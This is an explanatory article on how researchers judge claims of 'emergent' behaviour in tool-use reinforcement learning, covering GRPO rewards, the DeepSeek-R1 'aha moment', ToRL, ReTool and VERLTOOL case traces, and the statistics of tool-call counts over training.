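# How researchers detect and measure emergent behaviors in tool-use reinforcement learning traces

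## Rollouts, traces and what "emergent" can mean

Tool-use reinforcement learning trains a language model by having it attempt problems with access to an outside program, such as a code interpreter, a search engine or an image editor. A training algorithm then makes the successful attempts more likely. The reward usually depends only on whether the final answer is correct, but researchers who read the attempts often find behaviors that nobody wrote into the reward. For example, the model may check its arithmetic by running code, repair a program after an error message, or reword a search query that returned nothing useful. When researchers call such a behavior "emergent", they are making a claim about where it came from, and they usually also suggest that it does some good. The evidence they offer ranges from a single quoted attempt to experiments in which they alter an attempt and record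 whether the answer changes.

### The training loop

A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a task. The *trace* is the text it produces: the model's reasoning, its requests to the tool, the tool's responses, and the answer. Many papers use "trajectory" for both. *Rollout-Time Intervention* (2026), for example, represents a trajectory as a sequence of reasoning, tool invocation and feedback, repeated as needed and followed by a final answer, with a single reward of 0 or 1 for the whole trajectory.

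*ToRL* (Li, Zou and Liu, 2025) describes a simple version of the loop, in which a model solves competition mathematics problems with a Python interpreter. The prompt contains the problem and instructions to combine natural-language reasoning with programs and to put the final answer in a box. The model then writes its response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. When it finishes a block of code, the surrounding system pauses it, runs the block in an isolated sandbox, adds the output to the text and lets the model continue. A request that the system executes this way is a *tool call*. If the code crashes, the system adds the last line of the error message, because Li and colleagues expected such messages to help the model write better code next.

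The cycle can repeat until the model gives an answer or runs out of calls. ToRL's default setting allowed one call, after which the system ignored any further code and the model had to finish in prose. Such limits affect later counts of tool calls, because a model capped at one call can't show a tendency to make more.

Other tools need only a different trigger. *VERLTOOL* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training framework for search, databases, images and several other tools. Each tool has its own stop marker, and model output that ends in that marker triggers the call. A *turn* is the stretch of model output between two returns from the environment. A model that writes three search queries in one go makes three calls in one turn, while other turns may contain no call. In *ECHO* (2026), for example, one model action can hold reasoning, a tool call, management of the model's own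 context, or the final answer.

When the rollout ends, a checking program compares the final answer with the known solution. ToRL gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. This is an *outcome reward* because it depends only on the final answer. Calling the interpreter or checking its work has no direct effect on the model's reward. Li and colleagues also tried deducting 0.5 for code that failed to run, but left that penalty out of their default experiments.

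The last step is to update the model's weights, very often with group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) introduced. For each problem, GRPO samples a group of rollouts (16 in ToRL) and computes each one's *advantage*, which is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It then adjusts the weights to make the tokens of rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and the tokens of those with a negative advantage less probable, and it limits how much any one adjustment can improve the training objective.

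Suppose 4 of 16 rollouts get the right answer. With rewards of 1 and −1, the mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation about 0.87, so each correct rollout has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean and the group contributes nothing to learning.

Under an outcome reward, every token that the model wrote in a rollout has the same advantage. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as the common foundation for training models that act over many turns. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) treats tool use as a change to what the trajectory contains, not to the GRPO update rule. ToRL and VERLTOOL both mask the tool's output, or exclude it from the update, because the model did not write those tokens and training on them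 can make the run unstable.

GRPO can't reinforce a behavior until the model has sampled it at least once. When it rewards a rollout, it rewards every step, including those that contributed nothing. A habit that doesn't affect success should appear in both successful and failed rollouts, so the updates for and against it should roughly cancel over many groups. In a finite run they may not cancel exactly, and a habit that merely accompanies success can become more common as the success rate rises.

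Each update is one training step. Researchers save copies of the model, called *checkpoints*, at intervals. A run begins from the *starting model*. In ToRL, this is a *base model*, a pretrained model that has had no instruction tuning or reinforcement learning. In other work, the starting model has often already been fine-tuned, sometimes on examples of tool use, so it is not a base model.

### An invented trace

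The trace below is made up. The problem is to find the sum of all whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3 or 5.

| Part | Writer | Text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Turn 1, reasoning | Model | The multiples of 3 add up to 1,683 and the multiples of 5 add up to 1,050, so the total is 2,733. I will check this with a program. |
| Turn 1, call 1 | Model | `print(sum(n for n in range(1, 101) if n % 3 == 0 or n % 5 == 0))` |
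| Result 1 | Interpreter | 2418 |
| Turn 2, reasoning | Model | The program gives 2,418, which does not match. I counted the multiples of 15 twice. They should account for the difference, 315. |
| Turn 2, call 2 | Model | `print(sum(range(15, 101, 15)))` |
| Result 2 | Interpreter | 315 |
| Turn 3, answer | Model | 2,733 − 315 = 2,418. The answer is 2,418. |

The trace has three turns, two calls and two results, and the rollout earns the full reward. Call 1 exposed the mistake, and call 2 confirmed a figure the model had already found by subtraction. GRPO gives the same advantage to both calls and to the sentence containing the wrong total.

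### Three meanings of "emergent"

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, traces definitions of emergence back to George Henry Lewes in 1877. Research on language models most often uses the definition from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022), in which an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Work on tool use, however, mostly compares one model with itself at different points in training rather than models of different sizes.

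Researchers use "emergent" loosely even outside tool use. Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Position: Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes*, counted at least four senses in the literature. One is a property the model shows without explicit training for it, and another, close to the opposite, is a property it learned from its pretraining data. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, would reserve the word for cases where good performance comes with new, compressed representations inside the network. Researchers cannot establish that from a trace alone, because a trace records only what the model wrote. Three weaker meanings matter for tool-use training: *untaught*, *new* and *sudden*.

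A behavior is **untaught** if training never rewarded it directly and no prompt or fine-tuning example demonstrated it. ToRL reports in its abstract that its behaviors "emerge without explicit instruction". The reward fits that description, but the prompt asks for programs, so writing code is not untaught in ToRL. Using code to check a total already reached in words is a better candidate for an untaught behavior. Jiang and colleagues report emerging self-correction in VERLTOOL, but they also say that models do not develop effective tool use spontaneously without suitable reward design and initialization.

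A behavior that the reinforcement learning run did not teach may still come from pretraining, where the text presumably includes many worked solutions in which somebody checks a sum. Rogers and Luccioni argue that claiming a behavior emerged without any exposure would require proof that the training data held no basis for it. They knew of no way to prove this, even when the data are open. In practice, then, calling a behavior "untaught" can only mean that this particular run did not teach it.

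A **new** behavior is one that the starting model lacked. Testing for strict absence is nearly useless, because a language model gives some probability to many strange sequences of tokens. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) proposes a practical substitute, *accessible support*, which is the set of behaviors a model can produce within a finite budget of sampling and search. The paper calls training elicitation if it makes a rare but reachable behavior common, and creation if it brings an unreachable behavior within reach. Some behaviors are behind what the paper calls barriers, meaning that success depends on a chain of individually unlikely steps, and multi-step tool use is one of its examples. Whether a behavior counts as new depends on the sampling and search budget, so a claim that it is new is incomplete unless it states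 that budget.

**Sudden** describes the shape of a curve. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), for instance, reports a sudden increase in the word "wait" while a model trained without tools, and *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes capabilities that appear abruptly, at points that vary with a model's random initialization. Some jumps may come from the choice of metric. Others can be real and still involve nothing new, as a calculation from Li and Liu makes clear. When training maximizes reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for drifting away from a reference model, the best attainable odds between two responses are

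new odds = old odds × exp(reward gap / β).

Say the reference model checks its sum in one rollout for every thousand in which it does not, and β is 0.1. If checking is worth 0.5 in reward, the formula puts checking in about 13% of rollouts. If it is worth 1.0, the figure is about 96%. Doubling the payoff turns a minority habit into a near-universal one, although the reference model could already produce it. (ToRL trained without the drift penalty, so there the formula is a guide to the mechanism and no more.)

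A behavior can be emergent in one sense of the word but not the others. For example, a starting model might check its sums with code in 5% of rollouts, and training with an outcome reward might slowly raise that rate to 60%. The checking is untaught, but it is neither new nor sudden. Another model might never produce a tool's odd syntax in thousands of samples before training. If researchers add a few demonstrations and a bonus for each valid call, and the calls spread gradually, the behavior is new, but it is neither untaught nor sudden. A third model might already write code in a tenth of its rollouts, then receive a bonus for writing code and start doing so in nearly all of them within twenty steps. That change is sudden, but the behavior is neither new nor untaught.

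### Four claims in one sentence

A typical sentence in this literature might read "during training, the model learned to verify its answers". A reader learns that the model verifies answers, and may also infer that it does so more than before, that it could not do so at the start, and that verifying improves the answers. Each of these four claims requires its own comparison.

Researchers determine whether a behavior is **present** by comparing a trace with a written definition. One trace is enough to show that a behavior exists, provided the definition was written first. The invented trace contains a check and a correction. If result 1 had been 2733, the trace would have contained a check but no correction, and it might still have counted as "self-correction" under a loose definition. Estimating how often the behavior occurs requires a sample of traces, a *detector* (any procedure that marks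 a trace as showing the behavior), and some idea of how often the detector is wrong.

To show that training made a behavior **more common**, researchers need rates from at least two checkpoints, measured with the same problems, prompt, cap on calls, detector and sampling settings. For example, ToRL sampled with randomness during training but evaluated by always taking the most probable token, so rates from its training logs and its evaluations would not be comparable. Trace length also affects the comparison, because if traces grow longer over training, a detector that searches for a phrase has more text in which to find it.

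To show that a behavior is new, researchers need to search for it in the starting model, using the same tool and prompt and a sample large enough to find rare cases. With 16 rollouts, a behavior with a true rate of 17% would be missed about one time in twenty. With 1,000 rollouts, the rate that would be missed this often falls to 0.3%. If the starting model had already been fine-tuned on tool-use examples, researchers need to search the base model too. If the behavior is present in the starting model but not in the base model, fine-tuning introduced it, not reinforcement learning.

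The claim that a behavior **helps** is the hardest to support from existing traces alone. Comparing the accuracy of one checkpoint's rollouts with and without a check can mislead, because the model may check mostly on easy problems, which it would have solved anyway, or mostly on hard ones, which would make checking look harmful. A sound comparison keeps the problem fixed and changes the behavior. In the invented trace, a researcher could replace result 1 with 2733 and let the model continue from that point many times. If the final answer became 2,733, the answer depended on result 1. The researcher could instead remove call 1 and sample new continuations, to test whether the model would have found the double counting without it. Removing call 2 in the same way would probably change nothing.

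Removing the interpreter altogether is a broader test because it measures the overall effect of tool access, including ordinary calculation as well as checking. Any of these comparisons could also show a negative effect, because a faulty check can lead a model to abandon a correct answer.

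## The case for emergence from single traces

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a few lines from one rollout of its model DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Partway through an algebra problem, the model stops, writes that it has reached an "aha moment" and starts again. DeepSeek presented this as a sign that reinforcement learning alone can lead a model to reflect on its own work. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had no tools, but researchers who train models to use tools soon presented their own traces in the same way, sometimes also calling them "aha moments".

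### The "aha moment" of DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek trained the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base with GRPO. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company skipped the usual fine-tuning on worked examples because it suspected that human reasoning patterns would limit what the model explored. The prompt asked for reasoning followed by an answer and gave no advice on how to reason. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to putting the reasoning and the answer inside the required tags. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 rollouts per question. Accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

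In the excerpt, the model has to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a is greater than 1. It squares both sides twice and reaches x⁴ − 2ax² − x + (a² − a) = 0. The printed text then has a gap, followed by the famous line: "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." The model proposes to re-evaluate the problem step by step, goes back to the original equation, and has begun squaring again when the excerpt ends.

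The quartic equation is correct, but only one of its four roots solves the original equation, because squaring introduces false solutions. The quartic has no x³ term, so its roots add up to zero, and a careless solver might give zero as the answer. The model may have noticed this problem. The printed lines don't show whether it did, because the gap falls just before the interruption and the restart repeats the opening steps of the first attempt. DeepSeek doesn't print the final answer either, so a reader can't tell whether the second attempt went better than the first.

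DeepSeek attributes the excerpt to "an intermediate version" of the model and gives no step number, but it reports word counts that give a rough idea of the timing. Three experts listed ten reflective words: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". The combined count of these words rose gradually over training, to between five and seven times its starting level. But "wait" was nearly absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek also calls this rise an "aha moment", so the phrase refers both to a passage in one trace and to a change across thousands of traces.

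The counts are better evidence than the excerpt, but the late spike in "wait" may be partly due to a change in the length limit. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and it says accuracy and response length both jumped as a result. The occasional use of "wait" before step 7,000 came too early to be affected by this change.

In the peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (*Nature*, September 2025), Guo, Yang and colleagues print the same excerpt and link it to the same rise in "wait". They say the moment "clearly shows" the model's self-evolution, but their conclusion is more guarded. There they write that reflection and self-verification "seemed to emerge organically" and that pretrained checkpoints already have "substantial potential" for complex reasoning. The second remark leaves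 room for a rival explanation, that training drew out abilities the model already had.

The argument for emergence is still serious. No fine-tuning example showed the model a reconsidered solution, the prompt didn't ask for one, and the reward gave no credit for one. Reconsidering a problem uses tokens and benefits the model only if the answer improves. Yet passages of reconsideration appeared, and accuracy rose about fivefold over the same run. Guo and colleagues conclude that a model given only the right incentives will develop problem-solving strategies by itself. The evidence makes a good case that the behavior was untaught by the reinforcement learning run, in the sense used earlier. Whether it was also new depends on what DeepSeek-V3-Base could already do.

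The excerpt spread beyond DeepSeek's paper. An outside researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* called the model "quite influential". *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover DeepSeek's work, reports that the model "spontaneously learns to pause and re-evaluate" and illustrates this with a line that isn't in DeepSeek's excerpt. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) is more cautious, putting "emergence" in quotation marks and describing the behavior simply as reconsidering earlier text, often with "wait" or "alternatively".

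### Repaired code and checked answers

Tool use makes this kind of evidence easier to judge. When a program crashes, the interpreter's error message is an independent record of the failure, and the trace also shows whether the next program runs.

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ReTool*, applied the phrase "aha moment" to code. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model to solve competition problems with a Python interpreter, using an outcome reward. In the trace they show, the model has coins worth 1, 10 and 25 cents and must count the amounts from 1 to 1,000 cents for which the "greedy" method, which always takes the largest coin that fits, uses the fewest coins. The model's first program calls a function, `greedy`, that it doesn't define, and the interpreter returns a `NameError`. The model writes "Oops, the functions need to be defined in the same scope" and adds the missing definition,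 and the second program runs.

This repair supplies the one function that the interpreter couldn't find. "Oops" alone could be a verbal habit, but such a specific fix is hard to explain as habit. The trace also ends with the correct answer, 610, though it is less clear that the repair produced it. The second program tests only five amounts, so the count over all 1,000 must come from something that the printed version leaves out.

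Feng and colleagues call the behavior emergent because the model had no explicit training data for correcting code. However, their starting model had already been fine-tuned on long solutions in which code and interpreter output replaced calculations by hand. They also print a trace from before reinforcement learning in which the model, working without code, writes "Wait, no. Let me recompute each equation properly." The model therefore already stopped to correct itself in words. At most, reinforcement learning extended this habit to error messages, and confirming even that would require checking whether the fine-tuned model already responded to them in the same way.

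ToRL is a cleaner case because Li and colleagues started from a base model. They present two traces from the later stages of training as "interesting phenomena". In one, the model has to use Horner's method, which evaluates a polynomial by repeated multiplication and addition, to find f(−2) for a sixth-degree polynomial f and an intermediate value, v₁. Its first program fails with a `TypeError` because it treats a whole number as a list. The model's output then identifies what needs fixing, and a second program leads to the right values, 325.4 and −7. The model did repair its code, although v₁ takes only one multiplication and one addition by hand.

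Li and colleagues don't say which run produced this trace. A rollout under ToRL's default limit of one call could not have executed the repaired program, so the repair could not have earned its reward by running. The trace therefore comes from some other setting, possibly the two-call limit they used to train a smaller model.

The other ToRL trace shows a cross-check. Three people share twelve balls numbered 1 to 12, and the task is to find which other three balls Person C took. The model first reasons in words and answers 2, 10 and 13, although no ball is numbered 13. It then writes a program "to verify the solution", which prints 3, 10 and 12, and the model adopts those numbers. Li and colleagues call this reflection. But the printed trace has a gap between the program's output and the new answer, so the reader can't see whether the model compared the two results or just copied the later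 one. A model that always adopts the interpreter's output would leave the same visible record. Replacing the program's output with a wrong one, as suggested for the invented trace, would help distinguish comparing from copying.

Jiang and colleagues make the broadest claim. They write that models trained with VERLTOOL developed self-correction, iterative refinement and strategic tool selection, with mathematics models backtracking from errors, search models refining their queries, and software models learning to debug. They describe this as "genuine agentic problem-solving" and refer readers to case studies in an appendix. But in training, the web-search model received an extra 0.1 for calling a tool at all, and one version of the image model received a bonus when fewer than 30% of the responses to a problem used the image tools. A case study of either model can't show that tool use arose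 without encouragement. The mathematics model was limited to one turn in training and four in evaluation, so a reader also needs to know whether a trace came from training or evaluation.

### A table with "Yes" and "No"

By early 2025, the "aha moment" had become a test for replications. In *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) trained VisualThinker-R1-Zero, a small model that used no tools, to answer questions about the positions of objects in pictures. They compared it with DeepSeek's model and three other attempts to repeat DeepSeek's method with images. In the "Aha Moment" row of their table, DeepSeek's model, VisualThinker and one other attempt get a "Yes", and the remaining two get a "No". Zhou and colleagues question whether replications that lack the "aha moment" and the growth in response length are valid.

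They give no criterion for the row. They support their own "Yes" with an excerpt in which the model decides that a bed is not above a doorway and then writes "But wait! I can think of something else." The excerpt ends before the model says what else it thought of.

One trace is enough to show that a behavior occurs, but the evidence that it doesn't occur depends on how many traces the team read. Fifty random traces without an example are still consistent with a true rate of nearly 6%. If the team doesn't report how many it read, a negative finding may only mean that it read too few.

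The paper's results also give a reason not to treat the row as a measure of quality. VisualThinker scored 59.5% on CV-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning. When Zhou and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to an instruction-tuned version of the same model, it produced only short, generic reasoning but scored 66.0%. A model can therefore do better on the test without any "aha moment". The comparison doesn't show that reflection does harm, because the runs started from different scores, 31.4% for VisualThinker and 55.6% for the instruction-tuned model.

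### What one excerpt can establish

A genuine trace proves that the model can produce the behavior under the conditions of that rollout. It can't show how often the model does so, because training produces so many rollouts that even very rare behaviors turn up.

ToRL used 128 problems per step and 16 rollouts per problem, which makes 2,048 rollouts per step and 131,072 over 64 steps. A behavior that occurs in one rollout in 10,000 would be expected to appear about 13 times in those 64 steps. More generally, if a behavior occurs at rate p, the chance that it appears at least once in n independent rollouts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's full run produced about 5.3 million rollouts, so it would contain examples of far rarer behaviors.

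| True rate | Expected examples in 64 steps at ToRL's batch size | Chance of at least one | Expected examples in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's full run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 | 13,107 | over 99.9% | 532,480 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13 | over 99.9% | 532 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.3 | 73% | 53 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.13 | 12% | 5 |

The first two rows are the important ones. A team that saved its rollouts and searched them for "wait", or for an error message followed by a successful run, would almost certainly find an example at either rate. The excerpt therefore gives a reader almost no reason to prefer one rate to the other, although they differ by a factor of 1,000. (Rollouts of the same problem resemble each other, so the chances in the table are approximate. The expected numbers hold regardless.)

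An excerpt can be fairly strong evidence that a behavior is common if the researcher came across it while reading traces at random, but weak evidence if they found it another way. In 200 random traces, a behavior with a rate of 1 in 10 would appear about 20 times, while one with a rate of 1 in 10,000 would have only a 2% chance of appearing. DeepSeek, Feng and colleagues, and Li and colleagues don't say how they found their excerpts.

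An excerpt also lacks a comparison with the starting model. If that model already repaired crashed programs at a rate of 1 in 10,000, the same number of rollouts from it would also yield about 13 examples, and any of them would look just as good in print. All the tool-use traces described above end in correct answers, but this is weak evidence that the behavior helps, because researchers are likely to choose illustrations that end well.

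### In defense of reading traces

Researchers who publish excerpts can reply that excerpts are a starting point. A detector finds only the behaviors its designer had in mind, so somebody has to notice a new behavior before anyone can count it.

Zhou and colleagues provide two examples of what researchers can learn by reading individual outputs. Early in training, VisualThinker's responses became shorter because training quickly suppressed the base model's habit of generating HTML code. On a graph, that drop in length might look like a loss of reasoning. Their instruction-tuned model gained about ten percentage points in accuracy, but the gain may not reflect better reasoning. In one response, the model wrote only that it would measure the distance from the camera to each object, and then answered "box". The researchers didn't need a detector to discover either problem, and counting reflective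 words would not have explained them.

Traces also preserve the order and content of events. ReTool's trace shows that the second program supplied what the first one lacked, which counting tool calls or occurrences of "oops" would not reveal.

This is a good defense of excerpts as a source of hypotheses, and there is little reason for researchers to publish fewer of them. But some papers claim more than their excerpts can support. Feng and colleagues, for instance, write in their abstract that code self-correction signals a moment when the model "autonomously masters adaptive tool use". Mastery implies that the model repairs most of its errors, or at least many more than it used to, but a model that usually fails to recover could still repair one `NameError`.

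### How to make a case study stronger

The easiest way to improve a report of a single trace is to describe how the trace was found. A researcher who writes "we searched 130,000 rollouts for error messages and chose the clearest of 13 repairs" gives the reader far more information than the trace alone. It also helps to report the number of traces read, the training step, and the limit on calls. The full text is useful too, because the DeepSeek and ToRL excerpts omit text where a reader most needs to see what happened.

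Researchers who present hand-picked traces should also report a random sample. Suppose a researcher reads 100 random traces from a late checkpoint and finds the behavior in 30. The true rate is then probably between about 22% and 40%, which rules out a freak occurrence. Reading another 100 traces from the starting model, on the same problems and with the same tool, would allow a rough comparison of the rates before and after training. The reading would take perhaps a day or two.

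To measure code repair, researchers should sample rollouts in which a program crashed, because a model that never makes an error has nothing to repair. A model that repairs 80% of its crashes may still show few repairs overall because its code rarely crashes. Feng and colleagues generated answers to two years of AIME problems with every saved checkpoint, so they could have reported, for each checkpoint, how many crashes the model fixed in its next program.

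Failed instances are the hardest to find in print and probably the most informative. They would include a program that the model rewrites five times without success, a repaired program that runs but returns the wrong number, and a trace in which the model writes "wait" and then abandons a correct answer.

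## The case for emergence from counts over training

Researchers count tool calls across many rollouts to measure rates, which a single excerpt can't show. Calls are easy to count because the surrounding system has to detect each one to run it. Papers on tool-use training therefore often plot some measure of tool use against training steps, and several present the curves as evidence that the model learned on its own when and how to use its tools.

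### What researchers count

The table defines the common counts and applies them to the invented trace from earlier, in which the model works out a total in words and then runs two programs.

| Count | Numerator | Denominator | Invented trace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Call rate | Rollouts with at least one call | All rollouts | Counts as a rollout with a call |
| Calls per rollout | Calls | Rollouts | 2 |
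| Calls per turn | Calls | Turns | 2/3 |
| Code pass rate | Programs that ran without an error | Programs executed | 2/2 |
| Lines of code | Lines in all programs | Rollouts, or programs | 2 per rollout, 1 per program |
| Position of the first call | Length of the text before the call | Length of the whole response | About a third of the way in |
| Code before the answer | Programs written before the final answer | All programs written | 2/2 |
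| Executed share | Programs the system executed | All programs written | 2/2 |

Li and colleagues and Feng and colleagues use "code ratio" for what is in effect the call rate. This measure counts a rollout with one call the same as a rollout with ten, so it can stay flat while the number of calls per rollout rises sharply.

Small choices in a definition can change the result. The last turn of the invented trace contains no call, so leaving out such turns would give one call per turn instead of two-thirds. The count of code before the answer is even more sensitive to the definition. Both programs come before the final answer, but the model stated a total of 2,733 in words before writing either program. A script that treated this total as the answer would place both programs after it.

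ToRL uses code written before the answer as one of two measures of "effective" code. Li and colleagues explain that this excludes code that only verifies an answer already given. By this measure, a model that stops checking its finished answers has become more effective, although ToRL elsewhere presents checking an answer with code as a sign of reflection.

### The main curves

In ToRL, the share of responses containing code rose from 40% to 80% over the first 100 steps. Li and colleagues also report increases in the pass rate, the share of code that was executed and the share of code written before the answer.

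Feng and colleagues report that by the end of training, nearly 98% of ReTool's responses contained code, and the average number of lines of code was almost five times what it was at the start. The code also began earlier in the response. Over the same period, the average response length went from about 10,000 tokens to 6,000, falling sharply at first and then rising slowly.

Jiang and colleagues plotted the mean number of actions per response for six tasks in VERLTOOL. The model used the database less and less after a few dozen training steps when writing SQL queries, but its number of actions rose sharply when it answered questions by searching the web.

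In *CUA-GYM*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained two models to operate desktop and web applications from screenshots. Each click or keystroke is a tool call. During training, the smaller model went from about one call per turn to a settled rate of between 1.4 and 1.9, while its rollouts became 33–45% shorter at the same level of task performance.

### Why a steady change is evidence

With 2,048 rollouts per step in ToRL, random sampling should move the measured call rate by only a percentage point or two, so a rise from 40% to 80% is not luck in sampling. (Whether another training run would produce the same curve is a separate matter.)

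The curves also carry some information about usefulness, because GRPO compares rollouts of the same problem. Suppose a model attempts a problem 16 times and writes code in eight of those attempts. Five of the attempts with code succeed, and two of those without code succeed. With rewards of 1 and −1, each success has an advantage of about +1.13 and each failure about −0.88. The advantages sum to 5 × 1.13 − 3 × 0.88, or about +3.0, for the attempts with code and about −3.0 for those without. The update therefore favors writing code, although the reward depends only on the answer. If code had made no difference to the success rate, both sums would have been zero.

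When the reward ignores tool calls and the call rate rises steadily, attempts with calls probably succeeded more often than attempts at the same problems without them. This is stronger evidence than an ordinary correlation across problems because it holds problem difficulty fixed. A steady fall suggests that calls weren't worth making. In VERLTOOL, SQL calls fell while searches rose, which is evidence against the idea that training simply makes models produce more of everything.

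The inference has two weaknesses. Attempts with code may also differ from the others in other ways, such as being more carefully organized, and code use would then rise because it accompanies those differences. The inference also assumes that nothing else in the setup favored calls or penalized their absence, but the setup in each of these papers has some feature that could have done so.

### Prompts and caps

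ToRL's prompt tells the model to write programs. The reward doesn't enforce this instruction, so the prompt can't easily explain why the call rate doubled during training. It probably helps explain why the base model already wrote code in 40% of its responses. The code ratio therefore supports the claims that training made code more common and that code tended to accompany success, but not the claim that the model discovered programming as a way of doing mathematics. To measure the instruction's effect, researchers could repeat the run with a prompt that says only that an interpreter is available.

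Under the default cap of one call, the mean number of executed calls per rollout equals the call rate. When Li and colleagues raised the cap to two for their smaller model, average accuracy rose by about two percentage points, so the second call may have had some value that could not be seen under the default cap. They kept the cap low because calls are slow. An average training step took 118 seconds without calls, 237 with one allowed and 288 with two.

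The cap explains the rise in the executed share more directly. If a model writes two programs under a cap of one, the system ignores the second, and the executed share for that response is one half. The ignored program uses up tokens and returns nothing, so training could be expected to make such programs rarer, and the executed share did rise. Li and colleagues describe this as self-regulation of ineffective code and suggest "an emerging form of metacognition about tool utility". But the second program was ineffective because the researchers had switched off the interpreter. Their reading holds only in that the model adapted to a limit without any reward aimed at doing so.

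Caps on turns also complicate comparisons between tasks. Jiang and colleagues write that mathematical tasks typically require one to four interactions, while software tasks may extend to over 100. But the mathematics model was limited to four turns in evaluation and the software model to 100, so these ranges are poor evidence of how many calls each kind of task needs.

### Demonstrations before training

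ReTool's model had a different kind of head start because it was fine-tuned on solutions that already contained code. Feng and colleagues write that this stage teaches the model when and how to call the interpreter. A model that later replaces more of its calculations with code is extending a pattern it was shown. The final code ratio of 98% is evidence that reinforcement learning preserved and strengthened this pattern, but not that reinforcement learning produced it.

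The shorter responses fit this account. Feng and colleagues attribute the early fall in length to code replacing long calculations, which is plausible. The length limit probably also added some pressure. They set the maximum sequence length at 16,384 tokens, and the average response initially took about 10,000, so some responses may well have reached the limit. A response cut off before its answer would presumably earn −1. The reward has no term for length or code, but under such a limit it would still favor anything that helps the model finish.

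Response length also affects the measured position of the first call, which Feng and colleagues calculate by dividing the position of the code by the length of the response. Suppose code starts at token 5,000 of a 10,000-token response, or halfway through. If the model drops 4,000 tokens of calculation before the code, the code starts at token 1,000 of 6,000, or 17% of the way in. If it drops 4,000 tokens from the end instead, the code starts at token 5,000 of 6,000, or 83%. The ratio therefore partly depends on where the response became shorter. Later in training, when responses grew again, extra text after the code would also have lowered the ratio without moving the code. Reporting the absolute position alongside the ratio would resolve this. The curve is good evidence that code appeared at an earlier point in the response, but weaker evidence that the model learned to choose the right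 moment for a call.

The fivefold rise in lines of code is similarly ambiguous. Feng and colleagues take it as a sign of more complex code, but they also report that the total number of "correct" pieces of code on the test problems rose from about 1,000 to 5,000. They don't say whether "correct" means that the code ran or that it was part of a correct response. If it means that the code ran, and both figures cover the same responses, then lines and working programs grew by about the same factor, and the model may have written more programs rather than longer ones.

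A smaller experiment shows how closely tool-call counts can follow the demonstrations. In *Learning to Use Tools*, Xu and Wang (2026) trained a model on the Countdown task, in which it must combine three or four given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. The model could call a calculator up to about ten times, and the reward depended only on the final answer. Over training, executable calls rose from fewer than one per rollout to about one. Xu and Wang conclude that reinforcement learning encouraged tool use beyond what fine-tuning had taught.

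Their fine-tuning data suggest a more modest reading, that training made an already demonstrated call more common. They had appended one calculator call to each correct solution to confirm it, and had added one to each incorrect solution at the point of correction. The model had therefore seen one call per solution, and reinforcement learning seems to have made it follow that pattern more reliably. Some of the increase may also have come from better problem solving, because a model that never finds a candidate solution has nothing to confirm.

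Xu and Wang also report a case in which a fall in tool calls reflected a failing run. When they trained with GRPO, both reward and tool use collapsed after roughly 30 steps. They attribute the collapse to noisy updates from groups in which nearly all rollouts had the same reward. The drop in reward makes it clear that the model had not learned to do without the calculator, but a plot of calls alone could not rule that out.

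### Bonuses and budgets

The premise that the reward doesn't depend on tool calls is false for VERLTOOL's web-search model, which received an extra 0.1 for calling a tool at all. GRPO's normalization can give this bonus a large effect, even though it is small next to the difference of 2 between a right and a wrong answer. Suppose all 16 attempts at a hard question fail, and eight of them used the search engine. Those eight score −0.9 and the others −1. The mean is −0.95 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so each attempt with a search gets an advantage of +1 and each of the others gets −1. The advantages of the eight attempts with a search add up to +8, compared with +3 in the earlier example, where code did help.

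If the run used this standard normalization, the bonus could have driven much of the early rise in searching, especially on questions the model couldn't yet answer. Its influence would have faded once nearly every attempt included a search, because the attempts in a group would then mostly receive the same bonus. Only the first search in a response earns the bonus, so growth beyond one search per response needs another explanation. Jiang and colleagues propose that search results are too rich to memorize and that the questions can't be solved without them. That could still explain the repeated searches, but the increase in the share of responses with any search can't be separated from the effect of the bonus.

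Jiang and colleagues trained the image-reasoning model under two rewards, one for accuracy alone and one that added the bonus for image operations mentioned earlier and a small penalty for each operation after the first. They report that tool use fell to zero within a few steps without the extra reward. By the argument from steady change, this decline would mean that the operations were not worth making. Yet the version trained with the extra reward scored 82.7% on V\* Bench, a test of finding details in images, compared with 78.8% for the version trained on accuracy alone.

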